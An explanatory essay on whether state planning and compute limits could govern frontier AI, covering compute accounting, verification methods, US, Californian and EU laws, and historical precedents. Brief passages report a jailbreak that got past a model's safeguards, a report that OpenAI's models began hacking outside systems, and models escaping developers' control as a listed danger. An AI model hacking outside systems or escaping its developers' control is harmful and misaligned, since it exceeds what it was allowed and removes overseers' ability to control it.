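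*Emergency response measures for catastrophic AI risk*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argued that every frontier developer in China had worse safety and transparency practices than even xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. It recommended binding rules at least as strong as California's. DeepSeek's policy has since addressed part of the complaint about transparency, but it is voluntary.

Both sides have a point, because expanding the tests is a different task from slowing research. The regulator already has test accounts, examiners and the power to reject a model, so it could add questions about weapons or tests for deceptive behaviour without building a new system. It would need more expert testers, and probably fewer models to test. Slowing research would take a different kind of rule, because companies do not currently have to tell the regulator when they start training a model. A developer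 could build a much stronger model and use it for months to speed up its own research, and it would not have to file anything until it wanted to offer the model to customers.

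## Whether computing power could serve as a verifiable target

Training a frontier model takes thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity, even if the developer doesn't declare the run. Computing power, or compute, is therefore the part of frontier AI most like the coal and steel that planners have long counted. China already has a target for increasing compute, but a limit would be harder to set and check.

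### From chips to training operations

A language model learns from tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, the computer does about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. This gives a rule of thumb:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training a model with 200 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens takes 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second on 16-bit numbers, but chips spend much of their time idle until data arrives. If each of 10,000 chips sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, the run takes about 69 days.

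An inspector could therefore estimate a training run's total operations from the model's size and data, or from the number of chips and hours, and check whether the two estimates agree. DeepSeek published both sets of figures for V3. The model uses 37 billion of its parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which implies about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. The company reported 2.664 million chip-hours for that stage, so each chip would have averaged about 3.4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, a believable rate at roughly a third of its maximum. But all the figures came from DeepSeek, and the check would miss a false report whose figures had been made to agree.

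Electricity use is a rougher check. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026), a data page by an American research group, estimates that a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia draws 170 megawatts to run the equivalent of 81,000 H100s. At that rate, the 69-day run would need about 21 megawatts. A grid company would notice a customer of that size, but it could not tell from the meter whether the customer was training a model or answering users' questions.

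### Why a fixed limit ages

Suppose a government bans training runs above 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations. Researchers keep finding ways to get the same performance from fewer operations. If training efficiency triples each year, the same limit allows 3⁵ = 243 times as much effective training after five years.

The factor of three is close to the best-known published estimate. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, found that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. Over five years, the compute needed would fall by a factor of about 20 at the slow end of that range and about 4,000 at the fast end.

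| Compute needed halves every | Efficiency gain per year | Effective training allowed after five years |
|---|---|---|
| 14 months | 1.8 times | 20 times |
| 8 months | 2.8 times | 181 times |
| 5 months | 5.3 times | 4,096 times |

Later work has not settled the rate. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) used scores on many tests and estimated a somewhat higher rate. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) found that much of the past gain came from methods that help most at large scale, and that small models had improved far more slowly than people assumed. A limit that kept models small might therefore lose its effect more slowly than the table suggests.

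A government could lower the limit every year to compensate. With efficiency tripling, the limit would have to fall to about 10²³ operations after five years, which 41 chips could do in 69 days. Inspectors would go from looking for 10,000 chips to looking for a few dozen, which would be about as easy to hide as a small Bitcoin mine. A draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would extend monitoring to clusters this small, covering any more powerful than 16 H100s.

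Larger data centres create a different difficulty, because they shorten the time inspectors have to catch a run. Epoch AI finds that the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. The largest now, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has the computing capacity of roughly 1.1 million H100s. If the whole site could work on the example run at the same efficiency, the run would take about 15 hours, and monthly inspections would probably miss it.

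The formula also covers a smaller share of training compute than it used to. After the initial training, developers have a model attempt problems and reward its good answers, a method called reinforcement learning. A chart xAI presented with its Grok 4 model in July 2025 showed this stage using about as much compute as the initial training, so a rule that counted only the initial training would have missed about half the total. California's 2025 law on frontier AI, which places duties on developers whose models exceed 10²⁶ operations, avoids this by counting reinforcement learning and later modifications toward the threshold.

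Developers can also get better answers from a finished model by running it for longer on each question, and a limit on training would not cover that computation. Producing a token takes only about two operations per parameter, because the parameters are not being adjusted. The 200-billion-parameter model could produce 60 trillion tokens with the compute used to train it.

A cap on a country's total compute would cover all uses, but most of the burden would fall on users other than frontier AI developers. Epoch AI estimates that most AI compute probably does not go to frontier AI. The power cuts that Chinese officials used to meet energy targets were similarly indiscriminate.

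### What China's official figure counts

China's industry ministry reported that the country had 2,185 EFLOPS of "intelligent" computing capacity, the kind used for AI, at the end of June 2026. One EFLOPS is 10¹⁸ operations a second. The total means little without the precision, the number of bits in each number processed, because chips can do many more operations a second on shorter numbers. Xinhua's English report gave no precision, but a report on its Chinese site specified 16-bit numbers. At that precision, the total equals about 2.2 million Nvidia H100 chips. Epoch AI estimates from OpenAI's disclosed power capacity that the company alone has the equivalent of about 1.7 million.

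| Date | Official capacity (EFLOPS) |
|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 90 |
| March 2025 | 748 |
| End of 2025 | 1,590 |
| June 2026 | 2,185 or 2,400 |
| July 2026 | About 2,450 |
| Target for 2030 | 9,800 |

The Chinese Academy of Engineering (2025) reported the first figure, which came from the ministry. Nobody could have installed enough chips to raise capacity eightfold in the next three months, so the most likely explanation is a change in the precision at which operations were counted. According to *More than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025), the earlier national goal of 300 EFLOPS by 2025, for all kinds of computing, was counted in 32-bit operations. AI chips can do far more operations per second at 16 bits than at 32. Like the new definition of carbon intensity, the change may have been sensible, but it means that progress can't be judged by comparing figures from before and after it.

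Foreign readers have had the same problem. The Star's *China’s dark compute power could be 6,000 times higher than current estimates* (2026), a South China Morning Post story, compared an earlier official figure of 1,882 EFLOPS with China's entries in the Top500 ranking of supercomputers. The ranking uses a more demanding standard, under which the story puts the official total at only 120 to 230 EFLOPS. Most of the remaining gap exists because Chinese institutions stopped submitting their best machines to the ranking.

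There are two official figures for June 2026. The ministry gave 2,185 EFLOPS, while Internet Info Agency (2026) reported that the head of the National Institute of Data Development gave 2.4 million PFLOPS, or 2,400 EFLOPS. He described this as a rise of 50.9% since the end of 2025, which implies a starting point of 1,590 EFLOPS, the same as the ministry's figure for that date. The two counts therefore diverged by 215 EFLOPS in six months. At 16-bit precision, that gap is more than two and a half times the capacity Epoch AI estimates for the Huawei site, one of the largest in China.

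The definition is also unclear about whether the total includes idle chips, chips waiting for installation, or private companies' own clusters. An inspector would need to know this. The ministry reported that 71.4% of racks were in use, according to CCTV News' *MIIT Unveils Latest Developments in Computing Power, Humanoid Robots* (2026). That normally means the racks have equipment in them, so the figure is a poor measure of how heavily the chips are used.

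The industry ministry's five-year plan for the communications sector (2026) sets the 2030 target but does not specify the numerical precision or whether the target is binding or anticipatory. Reaching 9,800 EFLOPS from 1,590 requires growth of about 44% a year, well below the 177% recorded in the year to June 2026. If growth slowed badly, officials could double the reported figure for many chips by counting 8-bit operations. Because the target is a minimum, an official rewarded for building more compute may exaggerate a data centre's capacity but has no reason to hide the centre. A cap would give the same official a reason to hide or understate capacity.

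### The national monitoring platforms

The government is building systems to track the country's compute. The ministry's China Computing Platform had connected ten provinces by August 2025 and all 31 by September 2026. Xinhua described the platform as giving real-time knowledge of computing across the country, but also listed an unclear inventory of resources and slow monitoring among the problems that had led to it. This admission is notable because planners had been setting goals for compute since at least 2023, when MIIT's *Action Plan for the High-Quality Development of Computing Power Infrastructure* set out indicators for the next three years.

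The National Data Administration, an agency under the NDRC, has a separate trial platform that covered 1,450 EFLOPS at 16 bits in August 2026, according to 第一财经's *全国一体化算力网加快构建 20余家算力调度主体入驻* (2026). *China plans to quadruple computing power for AI* reports that the agency put national capacity at about 2,450 EFLOPS at the end of July. The platform was therefore monitoring about 59% of national capacity.

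Both platforms exist mainly to find users for idle chips. The ministry's includes a marketplace where more than 200 providers offer over 2,000 computing products. Providers looking for customers have a reason to report spare capacity, but a developer training its next model does not. In its action plan for linking computing centres, the government aims to give identifiers to "public" computing resources and gather them on national platforms by 2026. If "public" means capacity offered to outside users, a developer's private training cluster would fall outside the plan.

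Officials could extend the platforms to private clusters. The ministry counts 52 AI computing facilities with more than 10,000 accelerator cards each, which is a manageable number. But live data on how many chips are in use would still come from the operators' own equipment, just as sulphur dioxide readings came from monitors that power plants maintained themselves.

### An estimate from satellite images

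Outsiders can estimate a data center's capacity without asking the operator. Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, which the building has to remove. Cottier and Bye (2026) used this fact to estimate the Inner Mongolian site's capacity in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, an Epoch AI study. They identified the type, size and number of cooling units from commercial satellite images, estimated how much heat the units could remove, and inferred how much power the computers inside could use.

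The campus has three zones of almost identical three-storey buildings. Cottier and Bye excluded the northern zone from their estimate because it has very few cooling towers and so was unlikely to hold powerful AI chips. They estimated the other four finished buildings at 286 megawatts. One image showed what seemed to be water vapour above a cooling tower, and others showed coloured ghosting around the fans, which appears when the blades are turning. These signs suggested that three of the four buildings were running.

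The researchers had to know which chips were inside to convert power into compute. The images could not show that, so they used estimates of Huawei's sales and assumed that chips went into service four months after sale. They estimated that there were about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older 910B chips, with computing power equal to 81,000 H100s, or about 7% of Colossus 2.

The 90% confidence interval runs from 36,000 to 141,000. An estimate this uncertain can be used to refute a claim that Horinger rivals Colossus 2, but not to show that a site has exceeded a limit by 20%. It also depends on some Chinese figures. On its data page, Epoch AI multiplies each building's capacity by a reported rack occupancy rate of about 76% for the surrounding district. An error in that rate would make the estimate wrong even if the images were clear.

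Checking the national total this way would take far more work. Horinger's capacity is less than 4% of the official figure, and in a broad search Cottier and Bye found only two other Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed it, so most of the total must be at smaller sites. Trade records can help with those. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* lists a database that combines customs and production data to estimate which countries hold AI chips. Neither method shows what the chips are used for, which is necessary for verifying a limit on training.

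### Proposals for verification

Researchers and legislators have proposed several ways to fill this gap. Most serious schemes combine more than one, because anyone determined to break a limit could try to hide, divide or misdescribe the work.

| Proposal | What it would establish | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | Who holds each chip and roughly where | Makers have sales records, and location checks exist in early form |
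| Reporting by cloud providers | Who rents large amounts of compute and for how long | Providers already keep billing records |
| Inspections | Whether a site holds the chips its owner declared | Common in arms control, but no treaty provides for them in AI |
| On-chip records | What work the chips did | Mostly designs and early research |

A registry would be easiest to start with new chips, because so few companies make them. Registering chips that have already been sold would be harder. Epoch AI estimates that by the end of March 2026, Huawei alone had sold about 1.5 million chips of the two types found at Horinger. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in May 2025, would require advanced American chips sold abroad to have a way of verifying their location. One method is to send a chip a coded message and time the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip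 whose reply arrives within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometres of the sender. This can often identify the country a chip is in, but not the building.

Location tracking for chips has already caused a diplomatic problem. In July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia over the risk that its H20 chips could be tracked or shut down remotely. Nvidia denied that its chips had any such back door, and later that year it developed optional location software. A feature that reassures US officials about a chip's location can look like spying to Chinese officials, and a Chinese registry of Huawei chips would presumably look like spying to US officials.

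Reporting by cloud providers would cover compute that a national register misses. ServerNews, a Russian trade site citing the South China Morning Post, reported in October 2026 that China had remote access to foreign cloud compute equivalent to 1 million H100s that year, and that this would reach 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The first figure is nearly half of China's official domestic capacity. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) points out that a system's location does not necessarily determine who uses it. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government cannot know how China uses this compute unless providers have to identify their customers.

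A provider's records put an upper bound on how much computing a customer did. Someone who rented 10,000 H100s for 69 days could have done at most about 6 × 10²⁵ operations, but the invoice would look the same whether the chips had trained a model or run a chatbot. Providers could look more closely, but customers would lose some privacy. Reporting by providers also doesn't cover a company that owns its chips, unless the law treats its data-centre division as a provider. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates the compute each leading American developer uses separately from what it owns, because some developers rent most of their compute.

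Inspectors could identify some things that satellites can't, such as which chips are inside a building. They could also check whether the cabling supports the very fast connections that large training runs need. But a visit shows only the state of the site that day, not how it was used the month before. Owners also have good reason to refuse inspections, because an inspector who learns enough to verify a training run may also learn how to copy it.

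On-chip records are meant to show what chips have been used for. *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (Yonadav Shavit, 2023) proposes that each chip occasionally store a short fingerprint of the model it is working on. The developer would later give a record of the training to inspectors, who would rerun small parts of it to see whether the fingerprints match. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a separate processor, housed with the AI chip in a tamper-resistant case, that would monitor the chip and could enforce rules as well as record use. Chips already in data centres do not have this equipment, and replacing them would take years.

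The fullest survey of verification methods, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), describes six largely independent layers of verification. One uses security features built into chips, two use monitoring devices attached to chips, and three rely on people, for example by protecting whistleblowers. Baker and colleagues conclude that states could eventually verify compliance with rules on large-scale AI development, but that engineers have yet to build or seriously test many of the devices. They also warn that the same equipment could help a government concentrate power.

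A Chinese regulator checking Chinese companies would need much less of this. It could order a developer to declare its training runs, send inspectors to check the declaration against the chips and power bills, and install meters outside the company's control, much as Beijing took over air-quality stations from the cities. A foreign government would have little reason to accept the results. It would want equipment that Beijing could not alter, while Beijing would want proof that the equipment reported only what the two sides had agreed. Neither would readily trust a chip designed by the other's companies, so both would have to be able to examine the devices.

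## Where the precedent fails for privately developed AI

A government that can check a limit on AI also needs the authority to set one. Since 2024, American politicians, researchers and companies have proposed several kinds of coordinated national governance, in which a state sets common goals or limits for all its frontier developers and has the means to check and enforce them. Most proposals would leave the research in private companies, but the Chinese record mostly concerns orders to officials, so it applies to the proposals only in part.

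### A state-run project

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended that Congress establish a programme like the Manhattan Project to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI). *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) makes the security case for government involvement, arguing that Chinese agents have almost certainly penetrated every American frontier laboratory. An essay in Lawfare, a site on law and national security, also supports a national effort but argues for modelling it on the Apollo moon programme because the Manhattan Project was too narrow.

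Such a project would mainly speed up AI. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get* estimates that the project could carry out a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations by the end of 2027, about 500 times the largest at the time of writing. The estimate assumes that the United States would invest about the same share of GDP as it did at the peak of the Manhattan Project or Apollo.

Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, opposed the idea in a 2025 paper with Alexandr Wang of the data company Scale AI and Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety. Fortune (2025) reports that they expected a government-backed race to backfire and preferred deterrence, transparency and international cooperation. *An AI Manhattan Project is not inevitable* points out that armies depend on electricity, steel and computing, yet governments have kept buying them rather than nationalising the industries,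 because nationalisation is expensive and unnecessary.

China's atomic bomb is a weak precedent for a state AI project. The Chinese state was the bomb's only buyer, whereas AI already has a great many private customers. A test explosion could also prove that the bomb worked, but no single test could show that an AI model was safe.

Others want the state to own part or all of the industry. Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes* (2026) reports that President Trump named OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI as possible investments. Moon's *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has floated giving the public 5% of each leading AI company. The journalist Ackerman calls for full state ownership in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026). Adam Thierer opposes government control in R Street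 Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), noting that every major technological revolution eventually brings calls for it.

### Licences, limits and audits

Under a licensing system, a developer needs the state's permission to train or release a model. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would bar companies from releasing an advanced model unless they took part in a Department of Energy testing programme.

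A year later, John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating another Senate bill, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). The bill would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophes. The government could block a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. The senators had not published the bill's text.

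Anthropic has asked for governments to have a similar power over its own industry. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* (2026) describes the company's June proposal, which covers models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations by companies that earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research. Fudan University describes the approach of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as regulation modelled on aviation safety, with mandatory tests and outside audits.

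Few of these proposals would limit how fast companies train new models, but campaigners have called for stricter measures. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty would restrict training internationally. In October 2025, a public statement organised by the Future of Life Institute called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it was safe and the public strongly supported it.

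The main disclosure bill is a 269-page House draft from June 2026 by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan. It would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind would be audited twice a year. In exchange, states could not regulate model development for three years. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that House Democrats rejected the draft within hours. In Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), a safety group said it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

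### What the law requires now

No federal statute specifically requires American developers to test frontier models before release. In June 2026 Trump signed an order inviting companies to give the government access to new models up to 30 days before wider release (Washington Examiner, *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access*, 2026). The order gives officials no authority to approve or block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). The accounting firm EY notes that some developers had already agreed in May to give early access.

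On 29 September the heads of six companies signed a White House accord. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists its four layers: internal controls, a company team that checks them, an outside auditor, and a board committee that receives the reports. The accord creates no legal duties. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Trump called it "morally binding" and that Amodei, who signed it, called it only "a start".

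State and European laws do impose duties.

| Law | Models covered | Main duties | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Above 10²⁶ operations, with most duties only for companies whose revenue exceeds $500 million | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new model; report critical incidents within 15 days | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Similar | Similar, but report incidents within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
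| EU AI Act, duties since August 2025 | General-purpose models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents, protect the model from theft | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Two of these laws apply earlier in a model's life than China's filing rules, which begin at public launch. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the threshold, and it may learn this before training ends. California's law requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks they find in their internal use of models. The Commission can also restrict or recall a model, and since August 2026 it has been able to fine the developer.

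The US government can also act abruptly without a new statute. On 12 June 2026 it barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released earlier that week. Officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way around Fable's safeguards, according to Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Block Marks US Reversal, Warning to Silicon Valley* (2026). Washington Examiner's *Anthropic blocks most advanced AI models after US bars foreign use* (2026) reports that Anthropic disagreed with the order but suspended the models for everyone, saying this was the only way to comply. According to the South African newsletter johanosteyn, the shutdown ended when the company and the government reached an accommodation.

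### Moving companies without cadre evaluation

Privately developed AI lacks the strongest incentive in the Chinese system. A Chinese county chief may lose a promotion for missing a binding target, but a researcher at OpenAI loses nothing by ignoring a national goal unless her employer cares about it.

Governments can also use their purchasing to influence private AI companies. In February 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which can affect a company's eligibility for federal contracts, according to ConductAtlas' *Change record*. Anthropic challenged the designation in court. Jernite and colleagues report that major federal agencies committed about $7 billion to cloud computing contracts in the 2022 fiscal year, most of it to the few companies that also supply AI developers with compute.

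The size of a penalty matters as much as its existence. For a company with annual revenue of $30 billion, California's maximum fine for one violation equals about 18 minutes of revenue. The European maximum, 3% of annual revenue, equals about 11 days.

Public ownership would be a poor way to restrain a company. A 5% stake carries few votes, and it gives the government a financial reason to want the company to grow quickly. Local governments in China rescued weak carmakers for similar reasons.

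Chinese experience also weakens the original objection. Many provinces missed their energy targets despite cadre evaluation when new factories were worth more to them. Private manufacturers, whose managers faced no such evaluation, increased their real research when a tax break rewarded it, though they also relabelled other spending as research. A government can therefore influence private firms with money, but it should expect them to game the rules much as officials do.

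### Knowledge inside a few companies

The people who best understand a frontier model work for the company that built it. But few companies build such models. The Next Web counts Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and possibly Meta as large enough to fall under Anthropic's proposal, whereas Chinese officials had to check energy reports from thousands of companies. A regulator with five companies to watch could put a permanent team of inspectors in each. It could also compare the companies' records with those of the handful of chip makers and cloud providers they depend on.

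Even a permanent inspector might not learn what the staff know. Basu cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The same problem occurred in the Chinese cases, where the people closest to the work knew of a danger and those above them did not act.

Outside auditors would help only if the companies they audit could not influence them. Under the draft bill that Anthropic showed to lawmakers in October, evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and report any imminent danger within 72 hours. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) adds that the companies could pay the evaluators, as long as payment did not depend on the results.

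That condition would not have stopped Chinese cities from influencing their air-quality monitors by giving them other contracts. An AI evaluator that hoped to sell security advice to the laboratory it was evaluating would have a similar reason to be lenient. The rule would have to cover all business between evaluator and laboratory, which may be hard while so few evaluators have the necessary skills.

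### Five-year plans and fast-moving models

A five-year target for frontier AI would be out of date long before it expired. China already breaks its plans into yearly targets, and other governments could do the same. The European Commission can already change the EU AI Act's training compute threshold of 10²⁵ floating-point operations without a new law.

A yearly review might still be too slow. At the recent pace of growth, the capacity of the largest data centre would more than triple between reviews. Governments also take time to agree on rules. The White House finished its voluntary testing framework in August 2026 but had not published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Anthropic (2026) acknowledges that it is more confident in some parts of its own proposal than others because frontier AI evaluation is a young field.

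Frequent revision also creates a risk, as China's redefinition of carbon intensity showed. An agency that can revise an AI limit every year could turn a violation into compliance by redefining the limit. To prevent this, it needs to apply each revision only to the future and keep publishing the old measure.

### No score for safety

It is much harder to answer the objection that nobody can define "safe" or "general" AI well enough to tell whether a developer has met a target. The terms also change. On the day of the accord, Trump ordered the federal government to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official usage, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), so a target for "super intelligence" would cover even simple systems such as spam filters.

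After the June shutdown, officials reportedly wanted Anthropic to find and fix every jailbreak before release. That rule would be clear, but according to a Miami Herald commentary, the company and independent researchers said no safeguard could withstand every possible prompt. If no developer can meet a standard, officials have to either ban every model or decide case by case which failures to accept.

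Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026) reports that Anthropic's October draft would let the government block a model only if it posed an imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. Ackerman mocks the 50-person threshold as permission to harm 50 people at a time. The larger difficulty is that officials would have to estimate the harm before it occurred. If a test showed that a model made a novice 30% more likely to complete one step in producing a pathogen, two competent evaluators could disagree widely about how many deaths to expect.

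The list of dangers is also open to negotiation. Anthropic's June framework listed AI that automates its own research as a danger. The October draft, as Politico described it, lists biological weapons, cyberattacks and models that escape their developers' control, but not automated research.

Supporters of regulation can point to aviation authorities, which approve designs, require tests and investigate accidents without scoring "safety" directly. The comparison works well for common failures but less well for catastrophes. Aviation authorities have records of many millions of flights, so they can learn whether an aircraft that passes the tests is less likely to crash, while nobody has a comparable record for AI catastrophes.

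Regulators could instead set targets for things they can observe, such as whether a company ran an agreed test, reported an incident on time or kept its model's weights secure. But a company could meet all of these targets and still release a dangerous model. This is the trade-off that Naughton described for energy intensity, in which an indicator is easy to observe but fits the real goal poorly.

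### Rival states and open models

When China banned Bitcoin mining, many of the machines moved to the United States and Kazakhstan. A limit on AI in one country might likewise send developers, money and customers elsewhere. Open-weight models are even harder to regulate, since people abroad can keep running their copies whatever the developer's government decides.

Restrictions justified by national security can also hamper a country's own industry. If an order bars foreign nationals from a model, the foreign researchers who helped build it may have to stop work. Semafor's *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos* describes a fear that this could make frontier development unprofitable or even illegal, because the leading laboratories employ so many foreigners.

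A national limit would still reduce the danger from the country's own laboratories. A government with a large market can also influence companies abroad, as the EU does by applying its rules to foreign companies that offer models in Europe. If the country's laboratories led the world, the limit would also slow the most advanced work until rivals caught up. But if rivals were only months behind and kept going, it would gain little time and would mostly change which country had the most dangerous model.

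### Planners who want growth

Governments that could restrain AI mostly want to promote it. In the DigiChina collection, Martin Chorzempa finds striking similarities between the Chinese five-year plan and the American AI Action Plan. Both treat AI as crucial to competition between states, aim to speed up its development and spread, and support open-source models despite the safety risks.

In May 2026 Trump cancelled the signing of an earlier version of his executive order on AI testing. He told reporters he did not want to do "anything that's going to get in the way of that lead" over China and everyone else, according to San Mateo Daily Journal's *Trump signs an executive order that invites vetting of top AI models*. He signed a voluntary version the next month. A planning agency under a leader with that priority would probably set minimum targets for AI, as China's planners have done for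 compute.

Growth-minded governments do sometimes restrain an industry. China closed polluting power plants while pursuing rapid growth, and Washington restricted Fable 5 ten days after Trump signed the voluntary order. Both times, officials were responding to a problem they could already see. Jernite and colleagues describe federal influence over AI as largely a choice between amplifying the leading companies' reach and interrupting it. Angela Huyue Zhang similarly compares Chinese regulation to a heater with only two settings.

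One remedy is to separate the regulator from the agency that promotes the industry. The US Atomic Energy Commission did both jobs for nuclear power until Congress split them in 1974. A separate AI regulator would have less reason to overlook danger, but it would still need political leaders' support when a company or a rival agency objected. China's environment officials made little progress on sulphur dioxide until the leadership began evaluating provincial governors on the target.

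### What depends on one-party rule

California shows that a democracy can use some of the same tools. Besides the regional greenhouse gas targets, the state required electric utilities to get 20% of their power from renewable sources. Naughton, who lives there, wrote that these mandates worked reasonably well and kept broad public support, although some people objected that the costs were hidden. He also warned that continually adding such mandates would make the economy costly and hard to navigate.

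Licences, audits, fines and public contracts do not require one-party rule. The promotion tournament among officials does, because it works only if one organisation controls careers at every level of government. Some of Beijing's methods of pressing technology companies also depend on one-party rule. It can require an engineer to get permission for a holiday abroad, and companies have little hope of defeating a regulator in court. American companies can sue, as Anthropic did, and a judge may suspend an order for months. That delay would be a valuable check on a mistaken order, but it would be dangerous if the government was right about the model.

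Zhang writes in the DigiChina collection that China's hierarchy can align laws, permits and local experiments faster than a democracy can. Robotaxis operate in more than 20 Chinese cities but have approval for commercial service in only six American ones, although American companies started years earlier. She thinks democratic slowness is a drawback but also protects liberty and safety. Her example is about allowing a technology to expand, so it is weak evidence that China would be faster at stopping one its leaders wanted.

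In the United States, the division of power between the federal government and the states complicates any national rule. In China, local regulations are invalid if they contradict national ones. Several of the American bills would override state laws. Anthropic said in June that Congress should do this only if the federal law was at least as strong as the one Anthropic had proposed. Overriding California's law with a weaker federal one would make the rules more uniform but reduce protection.

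### American war production, 1940–1945

The United States directed private industry on a far larger scale during the Second World War. In January 1942 President Roosevelt created the War Production Board, which could tell companies what to make and decide who got scarce materials. Carmakers had resisted giving up their booming civilian business in 1941, but the board ended civilian car production in February 1942, and the companies turned to tanks, engines and aircraft.

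From 1943 the board controlled much of the war economy by allocating steel, copper and aluminium to the armed forces and other agencies, which passed on shares to their contractors. A factory could make very little without these metals, so officials did not have to supervise every workshop. AI chips could serve a similar purpose, since developers need them and few companies make them.

Some of Roosevelt's wartime production targets proved impossible. He asked for 60,000 aircraft in 1942, and factories delivered about 48,000. He asked for 125,000 in 1943, and they delivered about 86,000. In 1942 the economists Simon Kuznets and Robert Nathan calculated that the military's overall programme exceeded what the country could produce. Generals objected to their findings, but the military cut its goals for 1943. Kuznets and Nathan kept their jobs, unlike the Chinese statisticians whom the Party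 sent for re-education before the Great Leap Forward.

Private companies still cheated. In 1943 a Senate committee led by Harry Truman found that a Wright Aeronautical plant in Ohio had delivered defective aircraft engines, with the help of Army inspectors who were supposed to reject them. The committee could expose this because it was independent of both the company and the Army.

Companies cooperated partly because the government paid them well. It financed roughly two-thirds of the new wartime factories and equipment, guaranteed profits on many contracts and let executives work for Washington while their firms kept paying their salaries. Large companies got most of the business. Military spending peaked at more than a third of national output, and federal debt grew to exceed annual GDP. The government rationed families' petrol, meat and sugar, and controlled prices and wages.

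The system ended because the war it served was over. The government cancelled most military contracts in 1945, abolished the board that November and lifted most price controls the next year. Voters and companies had accepted the controls for a war with a clear enemy and an expected end. A limit on frontier AI might have to last indefinitely, against a danger that many people doubt. A government would also have to persuade companies to give up profitable work without large government orders to replace it.

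Some of the wartime powers survive in the Defense Production Act of 1950, which the Defense Department threatened to use against Anthropic in early 2026. Fortune called the threat "a sort of soft nationalization", as quoted in Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI*. The law lets the president make companies accept government contracts for critical goods, so officials would have used it to obtain AI rather than to slow it down.
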